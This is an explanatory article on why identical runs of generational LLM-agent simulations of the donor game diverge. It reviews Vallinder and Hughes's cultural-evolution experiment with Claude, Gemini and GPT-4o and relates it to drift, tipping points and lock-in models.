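# Path dependence and run-to-run variance in generational simulations of agent cooperation

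## What a generational simulation is and where chance enters it

A generational simulation is a computer experiment in which a population of agents plays a game, and the program then replaces some of them with newcomers that learn from those who remain. Social scientists have used these simulations for decades to study how cooperation arises among individuals who could each do better by being selfish. More recently, researchers have used large language models as the agents, which can write a strategy in ordinary sentences and then act on it. They usually want to find out whether cooperation grows or declines over several generations when all the agents run on the same model.

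Runs of the same simulation can end in opposite ways. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the same instructions and the same game, but only three became cooperative societies. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents compete or cooperate for the energy they need to stay active, also used five runs per setting and reported large variation across them.

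A run here means one simulation, from the first generation to the last. Runs with identical settings are replicates, and the spread of their outcomes is the run-to-run variance.

### The cycle

In Vallinder and Hughes's simulation, for example, each of 12 agents first reads a description of the game, reasons step by step about what might succeed, and states its strategy in one sentence. The agents then play 12 rounds. Before each decision, the prompt repeats the agent's own strategy and adds some information about its partner. After the last round, the program keeps the six agents with the most resources and replaces the rest with newcomers. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores and are told to modify this advice into their own strategies. Then all 12 play again. A generation consists of the 12 rounds and the replacement that follows, and a run lasts ten generations.

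All 12 agents use the same model, and its weights never change during the experiment, so a population can pass on what it learns only as text.

The cycle is much older than language models. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 players, each with two traits, boldness and vengefulness, that took whole-number values from 0 to 7, giving 64 possible strategies. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an online appendix on the simulation, each generation started with payoffs at zero, the players played four times, and the more successful ones tended to leave more offspring, whose traits could mutate at random. The language-model versions replace the two numbers with sentences and the mutation with rewriting.

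Designs also differ in who gets replaced and from whom newcomers inherit. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for pay. Their program removed only agents that went bankrupt, and each newcomer received a rewritten copy of one parent's instructions instead of advice from a whole group of survivors.

### The donor game and indirect reciprocity

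In the donor game, the program pairs individuals at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or can do nothing. Someone who gives once and receives once gains *b* − *c*, so everyone benefits if everyone gives, but someone who receives once and never gives gains the full *b*. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, donors choose how much to give and the recipient gets double, so *b* is 2*c*.

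Reputation can still sustain giving. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, and a donor's reward comes later from a third party. Direct reciprocity needs the same two individuals to meet again, and Vallinder and Hughes ruled this out by never pairing two agents twice in a game. Their donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much its partner in that turn had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back.

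The simplest reputation rule is the image score, which goes up when an individual gives and down when it refuses. Donors help anyone whose score is above some threshold. This rule holds out against free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. If *b* is twice *c*, *q* must exceed one half. But agents who help everybody earn as much as image scorers as long as everyone around them cooperates. They can therefore spread, and once they have, free riders get help despite giving none. More elaborate norms fix this weakness by treating a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation as justified. Two populations can thus give equally often and still differ in how well they would resist free riders.

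The doubling also compounds, so a modest difference in generosity can look very large on a plot of final resources. Agents start with 10 units. If nobody gives, the average stays at 10, and if everybody always gives everything, it reaches 30,720 after 12 rounds. The rules imply that a population whose donors always give half of what they hold ends at an average of about 394 units, and one whose donors give 60 percent ends at about 931.

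### Where chance enters

In older simulations, all randomness came from the program's random number generator. A seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, so a researcher can repeat a run by reusing its seed. Language models add randomness that the program does not control.

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how often it draws less likely tokens; at zero, it always takes the most likely one. Vallinder and Hughes used 0.8. Without this randomness, twelve copies of one model, given prompts that differ in little more than the agent's name, would write much the same strategy, and selection would have almost nothing to act on. The randomness supplies the variation the process needs, so it isn't measurement error that a careful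 experimenter would want to remove.

Experimenters can't always lower the temperature, either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user sets it to anything but the default, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Even at a temperature of zero, a commercial service can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. That order can change with how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. According to a forum summary of that paper, 1,000 repeats of one prompt produced 80 different answers on standard software, and a single answer once the engineers had fixed the order of operations.

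Seeding the model's own draws would help, but not every service accepts a seed, which is why Vallinder and Hughes left their sampling unseeded. Pilgrim and colleagues set a seed that fixes the arithmetic questions and the choice of parents, but the models' responses can still vary. Cohere, a model provider, offers a seed but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. For Google's models, seeding is only best-effort, according to the documentation of LangChain, a programming library. Researchers who run a model on their own machines have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a seed with each request, even at temperatures above zero, but runs about 34 percent slower on average.

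In many language-model studies, "seed 3" is just the label of the third run. Even perfect seeding would only let a researcher replay a run, but different seeds would still produce different histories.

Pairings also introduce luck. A recipient gets twice what its donor gives, so an agent that happens to meet rich and generous donors finishes high regardless of its own strategy. Agents that receive in the final round also tend to finish richer than those that give in it. Vallinder and Hughes removed this final-round advantage, but not the luck of who met whom, by having each generation play the game twice, with every agent a final-round recipient once, and ranking agents by their average score.

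At the survival cut, the sixth-placed agent stays and passes on its strategy while the seventh is removed, even though they may differ by only a few units from one lucky pairing. If the two tie, something other than the score has to decide, perhaps a random draw or the order of a list. Exact ties are most likely where all agents behave alike. In a population where nobody gives, every agent finishes with its original 10 units, so the scores provide no basis for ranking them. The tie-break can still matter, because two strategies that have led to identical play so far may respond differently to a generous newcomer.

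In the last step, newcomers read the survivors' strategies and rewrite them rather than copying them, so the same six strategies, shown twice, would lead to different new sentences. A model may also tend to rewrite in one direction, such as towards larger opening donations. This mutation bias shifts all replicates the same way, whereas chance differences in wording make them diverge. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral control, in which the program randomly picks both the agents to remove and the parents of their replacements. Any trend in this control must come from something other than selection.

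### What path dependence means

A run is path dependent if its later outcome, or the odds of that outcome, depends on earlier events in the run and not only on the rules. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argued that using the term this broadly had made it less precise, and distinguished several ways the past can matter.

In a state-dependent process, the next outcome depends only on the current state. In a process that is path-dependent in his strict sense, the order of past events can also matter. He named an intermediate case "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path"), where it matters which events happened but not in what order. A process is early path-dependent if, after some point, outcomes depend only on what happened before that point.

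Page uses urns as examples. The Pólya urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw raises the share of its colour from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, and it can settle at any value. Page calls this process merely phat-dependent, because only the count of past draws of each colour matters, not their order, though many writers treat it as the model case of path dependence. In his "cascade" urn, the outcome depends on early events alone. Draws leave the contents unchanged until the same colour comes up three times in a row, and then all balls of the other colour are permanently removed.

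Under this scheme, the donor-game simulation is closest to state dependence. Donors see only the current game, and newcomers see only the survivors' advice and scores, so generation 1 can influence generation 10 only through the strategies that the generations in between pass on.

Page also distinguishes dependence in single outcomes from dependence in the long-run distribution of outcomes. A process is ergodic, meaning its long-run distribution is the same wherever it started, if its rules stay fixed, it has a finite number of states, and every state can eventually lead to every other. He adds that with very many states, convergence can take so long that this prediction becomes meaningless. Free-text strategies allow an enormous number of states, and ten generations is a short time. A ten-generation experiment can therefore show that early events still matter at generation 10, but not that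 they matter permanently.

Vallinder and Hughes describe the split among their runs as "sensitive dependence on initial conditions". Page would reserve that phrase for deterministic systems, in which the starting point determines everything that follows. In a simulation with new randomness in every generation, a generous start can make a cooperative ending more likely without guaranteeing it.

### Three patterns in a plot of several runs

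Suppose a researcher plots the level of cooperation in each generation, with one line per run. An average of all runs could mislead, since the mean of three cooperative societies and two selfish ones may describe none of the five. The lines can scatter around a common course, crossing often, because something pulls a run back whenever it strays. Page also has an urn model of this, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. The lines can instead wander, with each generation starting from wherever the last one ended and nothing pulling it back. Drift, the chance element in who survives and whom newcomers copy, produces this pattern. Or the lines can separate early and stay apart, as they would if cooperation tended to grow above some tipping point and collapse below it.

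A single equation, much simpler than any real simulation, covers all three. Let *x* be the distance between a run's cooperation and some reference level, which is the common course in the first pattern and the tipping point in the last:

*x*(next generation) = *a* · *x*(this generation) + new chance

Suppose a run starts 4 percentage points above the reference level and no new chance variation is added. After three generations, its lead is half a point if *a* is 0.5, 4 points if *a* is 1, and 13.5 points if *a* is 1.5. In the last case, the lead keeps growing until the run nears full cooperation, while a run that started 4 points below the reference level falls toward zero cooperation.

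The same equation gives the share of the final spread that comes from the first generation, if every generation adds the same amount of random variation and the ceiling and floor are ignored. When *a* is 0.5, the first generation accounts for about three millionths of the variance among runs at generation 10, so replacing the founders would change almost nothing. When *a* is 1, it accounts for a tenth, and when *a* is 1.5, it accounts for more than half.

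Early generations therefore matter in the second and third patterns, but to different degrees. In a wandering population, the founders' luck affects the outcome no more than the luck of any later generation. It has a larger effect only under amplification. The two patterns can be hard to tell apart on a plot of five runs over ten generations, since wandering runs may also finish far apart. Longer runs would show the difference, because wandering lines can still cross.

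## The donor-game experiment in which identical societies diverged

Vallinder and Hughes designed their donor game as a possible benchmark. Developers mostly test a language model on its own, which can't show whether many copies of it will learn to cooperate over time. In the simulation, removing the poorer half of a population represents what might happen when users drop an agent that earns less than its rivals, or when a company gives that agent a new prompt or model. The paper came out in December 2024, and a three-page version followed in 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

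The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with five runs for each. Their makers have since replaced all three 2024 models, so the results do not describe current systems. In each run, 12 agents played the 12-round game twice in each of ten generations. This produced 1,440 donation decisions but only 66 strategies, 12 from the founders and six from each later group of newcomers.

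The agents never learned how many rounds a game would last. If they knew, the last donors would have no reason to give, because nobody could reward them afterwards. The donors before them could foresee this and stop too, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Hiding the length prevents this reasoning but doesn't change the payoffs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, objects that the game still has a finite number of rounds and that cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. An agent that happened to stop giving near the end would finish with more and be more likely to survive. One Claude strategy from generation 10 had a rule for the final 14 percent of rounds, but the rule raised donations, and the agent couldn't know when those rounds had begun.

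### Averages and single runs

All 15 runs together cost $86.

| Model | Cost per run | Average of the five runs | The five runs separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $10.21 | Rises across generations | Three became cooperative, two did not |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.09 | No reliable rise | Several rose and then crashed |
| GPT-4o | $6.90 | Declines slightly | All five declined slightly |

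In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with both researchers, the host put Claude's final resources at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini's at a few hundred, and said GPT-4o's barely grew. Agents that always gave away about three quarters of their resources would reach Claude's range.

The averaged plot hides the split among the Claude runs. Its shaded band shows the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely five runs estimate the average rather than how widely the runs vary. In an invented example, three populations end with 5,000 units each and two with 500. The mean is 3,200 and the band extends from about 2,100 to 4,300, so all five populations lie outside it. In the conference version, Vallinder and Hughes left out this plot and showed each model's five runs separately, together with their average.

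GPT-4o's decline was tiny in absolute terms because its agents gave little from the start. One founder planned to open by giving 20 percent, and one agent in generation 10 planned to open with 6 percent. If everyone always gave 20 percent, the average agent would finish with about 37 units, compared with about 14 if everyone gave 6 percent. Yet the decline is the most repeatable result in the experiment, because it happened in all five runs. If each run were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall only one time in 32.

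Vallinder and Hughes describe the Claude result in two ways that don't fit together well. They write in the results section that Claude's success "is not guaranteed", but in the discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities". The second statement fits the average, which rose and was far above that of the other two models. But anyone who sets up a single population gets one run, and two of the five runs didn't become cooperative. In the interview, Vallinder said that Claude's cooperation increases "often, though not always", which fits the individual runs better.

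### The option to punish

In a second version of the experiment, donors could also spend *x* units to take 2*x* away from the recipient. Laboratory experiments had found that this kind of costly punishment can support cooperation among people. The prompt mentioned that others might punish the agent too.

Vallinder and Hughes say in one place that Claude's average rose substantially and in another that it rose "somewhat." More of the Claude runs improved than before, but they still varied widely. Gemini's average fell sharply because its agents punished too much, in 14.29 percent of encounters. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65 percent of encounters. Its runs varied slightly more than before, but none became cooperative.

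Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. That is about four punishments across the five runs, which contain 7,200 encounters if both games of each generation count. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to reach higher scores, but four punishments can hardly have disciplined many free riders. The threat alone may have deterred them, or the extra sentence in the prompt may have led agents to write different strategies. This set of five runs may also have been luckier than the first. When two out of five runs fail under one set of rules, a somewhat better result under another is weak evidence that the rules made the difference.

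### The threshold hypothesis

The Claude runs already differed a little in the first generation. Agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 percent in the two runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes therefore suggest that there is a threshold of initial cooperation below which a society is "doomed to mutual defection".

These differences would be hard to see on a plot of final resources. A population that always gives 44 percent ends the game with an average of about 240 units, and one that always gives 54 percent ends with about 550. On an axis that goes up to 6,000, both would appear near the bottom.

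The strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print illustrate how small differences in wording could matter. Three Claude founders all planned to open with 40 percent. After that, two would give the average of the donations visible in the recipient's history, up to a cap of 70 percent, and the third would give that average plus 10 percent. If all 12 agents used the plain average, donations would stay at 40 percent throughout the game. If all 12 used the third strategy, and "10 percent" meant ten percentage points, donations would rise by about five points per round and reach 99 percent in round 12. A real population mixes 12 strategies, so any single phrase would have a much smaller effect.

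The first generation's average donation therefore reflects both initial generosity and how agents reacted to each other. Only the donors in round 1 decide without information about what others have done. Later donors react to earlier donations, so a population that averages 54 percent may have started out more generous, or it may have contained rules that pushed donations up during play.

The two runs that failed were also the two with the least generous first generations. If first-generation donations had nothing to do with success, the chance of this would be one in ten, because there are ten equally likely ways to pick two runs out of five. No result with five runs and two failures could have given stronger evidence, since first-generation donations already separate the failures from the successes perfectly.

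One in ten is weak evidence, especially because Vallinder and Hughes formed the hypothesis after seeing which runs had failed. They might have noticed some other feature of the first generation, such as how much the strategies varied or how harshly they treated low donors. With five unrelated features, the chance that at least one would separate the runs perfectly in the expected direction is about 41 percent. Nothing suggests that they searched in this way, but the hypothesis came from these five runs, so it has to be tested on others.

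The paper's supplement plots ten additional Claude runs with the same settings, but the text gives first-generation donations only for the original five. The same figures for the new runs would test the hypothesis much better, because it was formed before anyone had compared it with those runs. If four of the ten had failed, for example, the probability that those four were also the least generous at the start by chance would be one in 210.

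Even perfect separation wouldn't prove that a threshold exists. An early lead also tends to persist when a population's cooperation level drifts randomly, so failures would still be more common among populations that started low. With a threshold, the lead would also have to grow, and the next section explains when theory predicts this.

Results from the other two models make a simple threshold less plausible. In the best run of each model, Claude's founders were not much more generous than Gemini's. Several Gemini runs also rose for a while and then crashed, which shouldn't happen if a population is safe once it has passed the threshold. One possible reason, given in the interview, is that a newcomer to a very generous society can work out from the survivors' strategies that it would do best by giving nothing.

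Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that he had tried different prompts with GPT-4o agents, though not systematically. Reminding the agents that others would return their cooperation had surprisingly little effect. Giving them all the same personality profile, chosen to favour cooperation, made them far more generous, but he never saw their cooperation grow from one generation to the next. If these informal results hold, a generous start isn't enough to make cooperation grow in every model. A threshold might still exist for Claude alone, or differ between models.

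A proper test would control the first generation's generosity. A researcher could write one set of 12 founder strategies and vary only the amounts, so that populations start by giving 35, 45, 55 or 65 percent. The researcher would assign runs to these levels at random and decide in advance what counts as a cooperative ending, since Vallinder and Hughes gave no cutoff for success.

If there is a threshold, the share of successful runs should jump between two neighbouring levels. If early leads merely persist, the share should rise gradually, and if the founders don't matter, it should stay flat. Holding the rest of each strategy fixed matters because generous founders might also write better rules for dealing with free riders, and nobody could separate the two effects in unplanned runs. Ten runs at each of the four levels would have cost about $408 at the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid.

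Such an experiment would show what a population needs to become cooperative, but not what would later undo that cooperation. Hughes raised that question in the interview, using the physics term hysteresis. For example, a material that changes state when heated to 70 degrees may have to cool to 50 before it changes back. If populations of agents behave like this, one that has collapsed might need much more generosity to recover than it would have needed to avoid the collapse. To find out, a researcher would have to change the strategies partway through a run, in both cooperative and selfish populations.

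### Why the models differed

Vallinder and Hughes also wanted to know why cooperation grew with Claude and not with the other models. For each model, they chose the run that ended with the most resources and tracked every agent's average donation. In these runs, average donations rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations.

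Claude's founders may be more generous, which would raise donations in every later round because agents respond to what others give. The data are consistent with this, although Claude's lead over Gemini was small. Generous founders alone would explain a higher level of cooperation, but not a rise over ten generations.

Claude's strategies may also be better at withholding help from free riders, so that generous agents are more likely to survive. In six generations of the Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents the program removed. This happened in only two generations of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes rightly call the effect "quite weak", since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in nine tosses about a quarter of the time. A coin may be too strict a comparison, though, because every donation makes the donor poorer. Without some reward for generosity,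 generous agents should survive less than half the time.

The remaining explanation is mutation bias. Claude may make the survivors' advice more generous when rewriting it, while GPT-4o makes it less generous. In the two runs Vallinder and Hughes examined, new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors of the previous generation, and new GPT-4o agents gave less. If this bias is the main cause, selection contributes little to the result, and cooperation might rise even if the program removed agents at random. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and their conference version mentions only the founders' generosity and the survival of generous agents. Pilgrim and colleagues later added their neutral control to address this gap.

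Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing the bias by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. An experimenter could show the same six survivors' strategies to many newcomers and measure whether the newcomers' own strategies are more or less generous. It would be worth doing this with both a generous set of survivors and a stingy one, because a bias that always favours generosity can't explain why two Claude runs failed. A bias that depends on the strategies shown could explain it, since newcomers might raise donations further in a generous society and lower them in a stingy one.

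All three explanations rest on the best run of each model, which is a poor way to learn why runs diverge. A successful Claude run can't show whether the failed runs lacked the same features. Comparing the two failed runs with the three successful ones would have been more informative and required no new runs.

Vallinder and Hughes checked whether the differences between models depended on the details of the game. They got the same broad pattern when recipients received 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of twice. Donors' information about past behaviour mattered more. When donors could see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less with Claude, and Gemini's increases disappeared.

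A longer history could help by letting agents recognise a justified refusal, or just by giving them a better idea of how much others usually give. Hughes said in the interview that preliminary experiments favoured the second, simpler explanation. Claude agents seemed to punish someone who had refused to help a free rider as much as they punished the free rider. Cooperative Claude societies may therefore lack the more elaborate norms that in theory protect cooperation, even though their strategies grew much more complicated. One strategy from generation 10 started by donating 62 percent, weighted three earlier donations differently, and added a small random adjustment.

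Vallinder also tried a mixed society that started with four agents of each model, with two more of each joining in every later generation. It scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone, and its scores declined a little over time, so including some generous agents doesn't guarantee that a society becomes cooperative. He thinks that the more selfish GPT-4o agents took advantage of the others at first, and that the others then adjusted their strategies.

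### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a direct replication with more runs. The closest is *cultural_evolution*, for which the GitHub user CakeCrusher wrote new code for the experiment, kept the original numbers of agents, rounds and generations, and reported a single run. The code needs an OpenAI account, so that run presumably used one of OpenAI's models instead of Claude. Even with Claude, one more run couldn't settle how often a population succeeds.

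A related simulation by another team has fared better. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, published in 2024, language-model agents share a limited resource that they can use up. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* reproduced its results "to a large degree", including those on model size, and extended the work to newer models.

This hasn't happened for the donor game, though neither money nor access to the code explains why. Thirty more Claude runs would have cost about $306 at the original price, and 100 Gemini runs would have cost $9. Vallinder and Hughes released their code, and Hughes invited listeners to try other models by changing little more than an access key. But testing a newer model wouldn't show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations become cooperative. Researchers would need the same model for that, and they can use it only as long as Anthropic offers it.

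## Why small populations turn early chance into lasting differences

A threshold is one possible reason an early lead might last, and theories that predate language-model agents by decades offer further explanations. Population geneticists have shown that chance alone can carry a small population to an extreme and leave it there. Game theorists have described games in which cooperating benefits a player only if enough others cooperate too, and economists have studied what happens when people choose whatever is already popular. In all of these theories, one lucky individual has more influence among the first 12 than among the first 1,200.

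### Drift

If two strategies earn exactly the same payoff, selection can't favour either, and their numbers change only through drift. The name is slightly misleading because the process has no preferred direction, and *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a text on the mathematics of changing populations, suggests "genetic diffusion" instead.

The Moran process is a simple model of drift. In each step, the program picks one agent at random to reproduce and one at random to die, and a copy of the first replaces the second. Suppose four of 12 agents use strategy A and eight use strategy B. The number of A agents rises if an A reproduces and a B dies, which has a probability of 4/12 × 8/12, or 22 percent. It falls if a B reproduces and an A dies, which is equally likely. In the other 56 percent of steps, the two agents use the same strategy and nothing changes.

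Since steps up and down are equally likely, the expected number of A agents stays at four. But in each run, all 12 agents eventually use the same strategy and have no other to copy. That strategy has reached fixation. If A reaches fixation with probability *p*, the expected final number of A agents is 12*p*. This must equal four, so *p* is one third. In general, a neutral strategy held by a share *x* of the agents reaches fixation with probability *x*. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) derive the same result by a longer route in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* and add that it holds for any random walk that is equally likely to step up or down.

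A researcher might run this simulation five times from the same start, each time until fixation. In 86 percent of such experiments, each strategy would reach fixation in at least one run, although neither has any advantage.

In the Wright-Fisher model, a new generation replaces the whole population at once. Each of the *N* newcomers copies a randomly chosen parent from the old generation, and several may copy the same one. *Structural Drift* (2010), a paper on chains of learners, compares this to flipping a biased coin many times and then resetting its bias to the share of heads. If six of 12 agents use A, the next generation has exactly six A agents only 23 percent of the time.

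One way to measure variety is the probability that two randomly chosen agents use different strategies. Two newcomers pick the same parent with probability 1/*N*, which makes them identical. Otherwise, they differ as often as two randomly chosen agents of the old generation did. Expected variety therefore falls by a fraction 1/*N* each generation. (*Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024) gives the loss as 1/(2*N*) because it considers organisms that carry two copies of each gene.) With 12 agents, about 42 percent of the original variety is expected to remain after ten generations, compared with 92 percent for 120 agents and 99 percent for 1,200.

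Runs grow apart as they lose variety, because some lose mostly A and others mostly B. If every run starts with equal numbers of A and B, the share of A after ten generations has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 38 percentage points with 12 agents, 14 with 120, and 5 with 1,200.

The donor game falls between the two models because six agents survive each replacement and newcomers fill the other six places. If survival were random and each newcomer copied one survivor, variety would shrink by about 13 percent per replacement, leaving about a quarter of it after ten. This loss is as fast as in a Wright-Fisher population of eight agents, because everyone in the next generation descends from six individuals. The market of Pilgrim and colleagues is closer to the Moran process, since agents leave only when they go bankrupt.

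Drift can explain why identical runs end far apart but not why their average changes, because chance raises cooperation in some runs as much as it lowers it in others. Claude's average rose greatly over ten generations and all five GPT-4o runs declined, so selection or mutation bias must also have affected both models' runs.

### Tipping points

Under pure drift, cooperation is no more likely to rise in a population where 60 percent cooperate than in one where 40 percent do. A tipping point can arise when payoffs depend on how many others cooperate.

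Let *x* be the share of cooperators, and let everyone meet partners at random. A cooperator earns *R* from meeting another cooperator and *S* from meeting a free rider. A free rider earns *T* from meeting a cooperator and *P* from meeting another free rider. On average, then:

cooperators earn *xR* + (1 − *x*)*S*

free riders earn *xT* + (1 − *x*)*P*

The two are equal at

*x\** = (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *S* − *T* + *P*)

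If *R* is greater than *T* and *P* is greater than *S*, each strategy does best when it is common. When the cooperators' share is above the tipping point *x\**, they earn more and their share grows. Below *x\**, their share shrinks. The population can stay at *x\**, but any small change in the share moves it away. Traulsen and Hauert call this bistability. Games with other payoffs have no tipping point. If one strategy earns more at every share, it takes over from any starting mix, and if each strategy does best when rare, the population settles at a mixture of the two.

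The plain donor game has no tipping point. Whatever others do, a free rider saves the cost of giving and loses nothing by it, as the payoffs in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* illustrate. Reputation can change this. Suppose cooperators refuse to help anyone they know to be a free rider, and they know a partner's reputation with probability *q*. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives a payoff scheme for this case. With a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, and each pair playing once in each role, it becomes:

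| Meeting | Payoff | If *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator (*R*) | *b* − *c* | 1 |
| Cooperator meets free rider (*S*) | −*c*(1 − *q*) | −0.25 |
| Free rider meets cooperator (*T*) | *b*(1 − *q*) | 0.5 |
| Free rider meets free rider (*P*) | 0 | 0 |

The formula then gives *x\** = *c*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(*b* − *c*)), which is one third in the example. If half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.375 on average and free riders earn 0.25. If a fifth cooperates, the averages are 0 for cooperators and 0.1 for free riders.

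Cooperators do badly when rare because they mostly meet free riders, whom they sometimes help by mistake, and seldom meet anyone who will help them. When cooperators are common, most of their partners help them, while free riders get help only from donors who don't know their reputation.

When *b* is twice *c*, the tipping point is (1 − *q*)/*q*. It is 67 percent if donors know reputations 60 percent of the time, and 11 percent if they know them 90 percent of the time. Cooperation grew less among Claude agents that saw a shorter history of donations, which fits this pattern but has other possible explanations. The calculation assumes that nobody mistakes a justified refusal for free riding. If agents do make this mistake, as Hughes suspected Claude did, cooperators surrounded by free riders lose their good reputation, and cooperation becomes harder to start.

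More elaborate norms don't necessarily remove the problem. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* discusses a group of norms, the "leading eight", that produce almost full cooperation and resist invaders once everyone follows them. This stability doesn't imply that these norms can spread from a few followers.

In a small population, a tipping point is less sharp than the formula suggests. It also shifts, because an agent can't meet itself, so each cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. In the example, this raises the tipping point from 33 percent to 44 percent with 12 agents and to 34 percent with 120.

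Traulsen and Hauert give a formula for the chance that a strategy reaches fixation when payoffs affect reproduction. The table applies it to the example, with each agent reproducing in proportion to e^(5.5 × its average payoff). At this strength of selection, if six of the 12 agents cooperate, each cooperator is 28 percent more likely to reproduce than each free rider.

| Share of cooperators at the start | Chance that cooperation takes over, by drift alone | With payoffs, 12 agents | With payoffs, 120 agents |
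|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| 33% | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| 42% | 42% | 42% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | over 99% |
| 58% | 58% | 85% | over 99% |

A population of 12 agents that starts half cooperative is above its tipping point but still fails a third of the time, while a population of 120 with the same starting share almost always succeeds. Vallinder and Hughes's word "doomed" would therefore be too strong for 12 agents even if a threshold exists.

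When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and the population is large, a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of free riders than it would be under drift alone if *x\** is below one third. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) reviews this one-third rule, which holds for both the Moran process and the Wright-Fisher model. In the donor game with doubling, *x\** is below one third only if donors know reputations more than three quarters of the time.

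Data from newer models suggest that tipping points depend on the model and the prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet many times and each can exploit the other. Each model received three styles of prompt, which makes 12 combinations. If only cooperative and aggressive strategies meet, the payoffs imply a tipping point in three of the combinations. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, the tipping point is 28 percent cooperators for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash after the model had revised its own strategies. In the other nine combinations, cooperative strategies earn more at every share of cooperators, though only barely in one.

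These payoffs come from repeated meetings between the same players, so they don't show whether the donor game has a tipping point. Also, *x\** is a share of agents, whereas Vallinder and Hughes's threshold is an average donation. Their agents can give any amount, so the two-strategy formula doesn't give a threshold in donations.

### Copying what is already popular

Early luck can also last because newcomers imitate what others do, whether or not it benefits them. In the Pólya urn, each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, much as a newcomer adds one more user of whatever strategy it copies. If the urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, the first two draws are equally likely to give two maroon balls, two brown balls or one of each. After any number of draws, every possible count of maroon draws is equally likely, so the long-run share of maroon is equally likely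 to fall anywhere between zero and one.

The fewer balls there are at the start, the more the early draws matter. With one ball of each colour, the final share has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across repetitions. With six of each it is 14 points, and with 60 of each it is 4.5.

The urn's expected share never changes, as in drift. Its actual share settles because the urn keeps growing, whereas a simulation with a fixed number of agents keeps replacing them and can drift to fixation.

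The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how popularity can produce an outright winner. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he argued that random events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the best available. He had set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

In this model, people choose between technologies A and B one after another. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so someone who prefers A will still choose B if B is far enough ahead.

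For example, suppose a lead of three adopters is enough to change anyone's mind. Until then, everyone follows their natural preference, so each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Once either technology leads by three, everyone chooses it and its lead keeps growing. Lock-in takes nine adopters on average, and the first adopter raises their technology's chance of winning from 50 to about 67 percent. If the required lead were 30, lock-in would take 900 adopters on average, and the first would raise that chance only from 50 to about 52 percent.

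Arthur also analyzed the case without this feedback. If a technology's value doesn't depend on how many people use it, everyone chooses the one they naturally prefer, and each technology ends up with half the market in nearly every history. If a technology gets worse as more people adopt it, people switch to whichever is behind, and the shares again even out. The random order in which people arrive has a lasting effect only when adoption makes a technology more attractive. Even then, both technologies can survive if the improvements eventually run out.

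A convention can win without being better in any way. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550. A population of agents could similarly settle on low donations just because several of its early survivors happened to give little.

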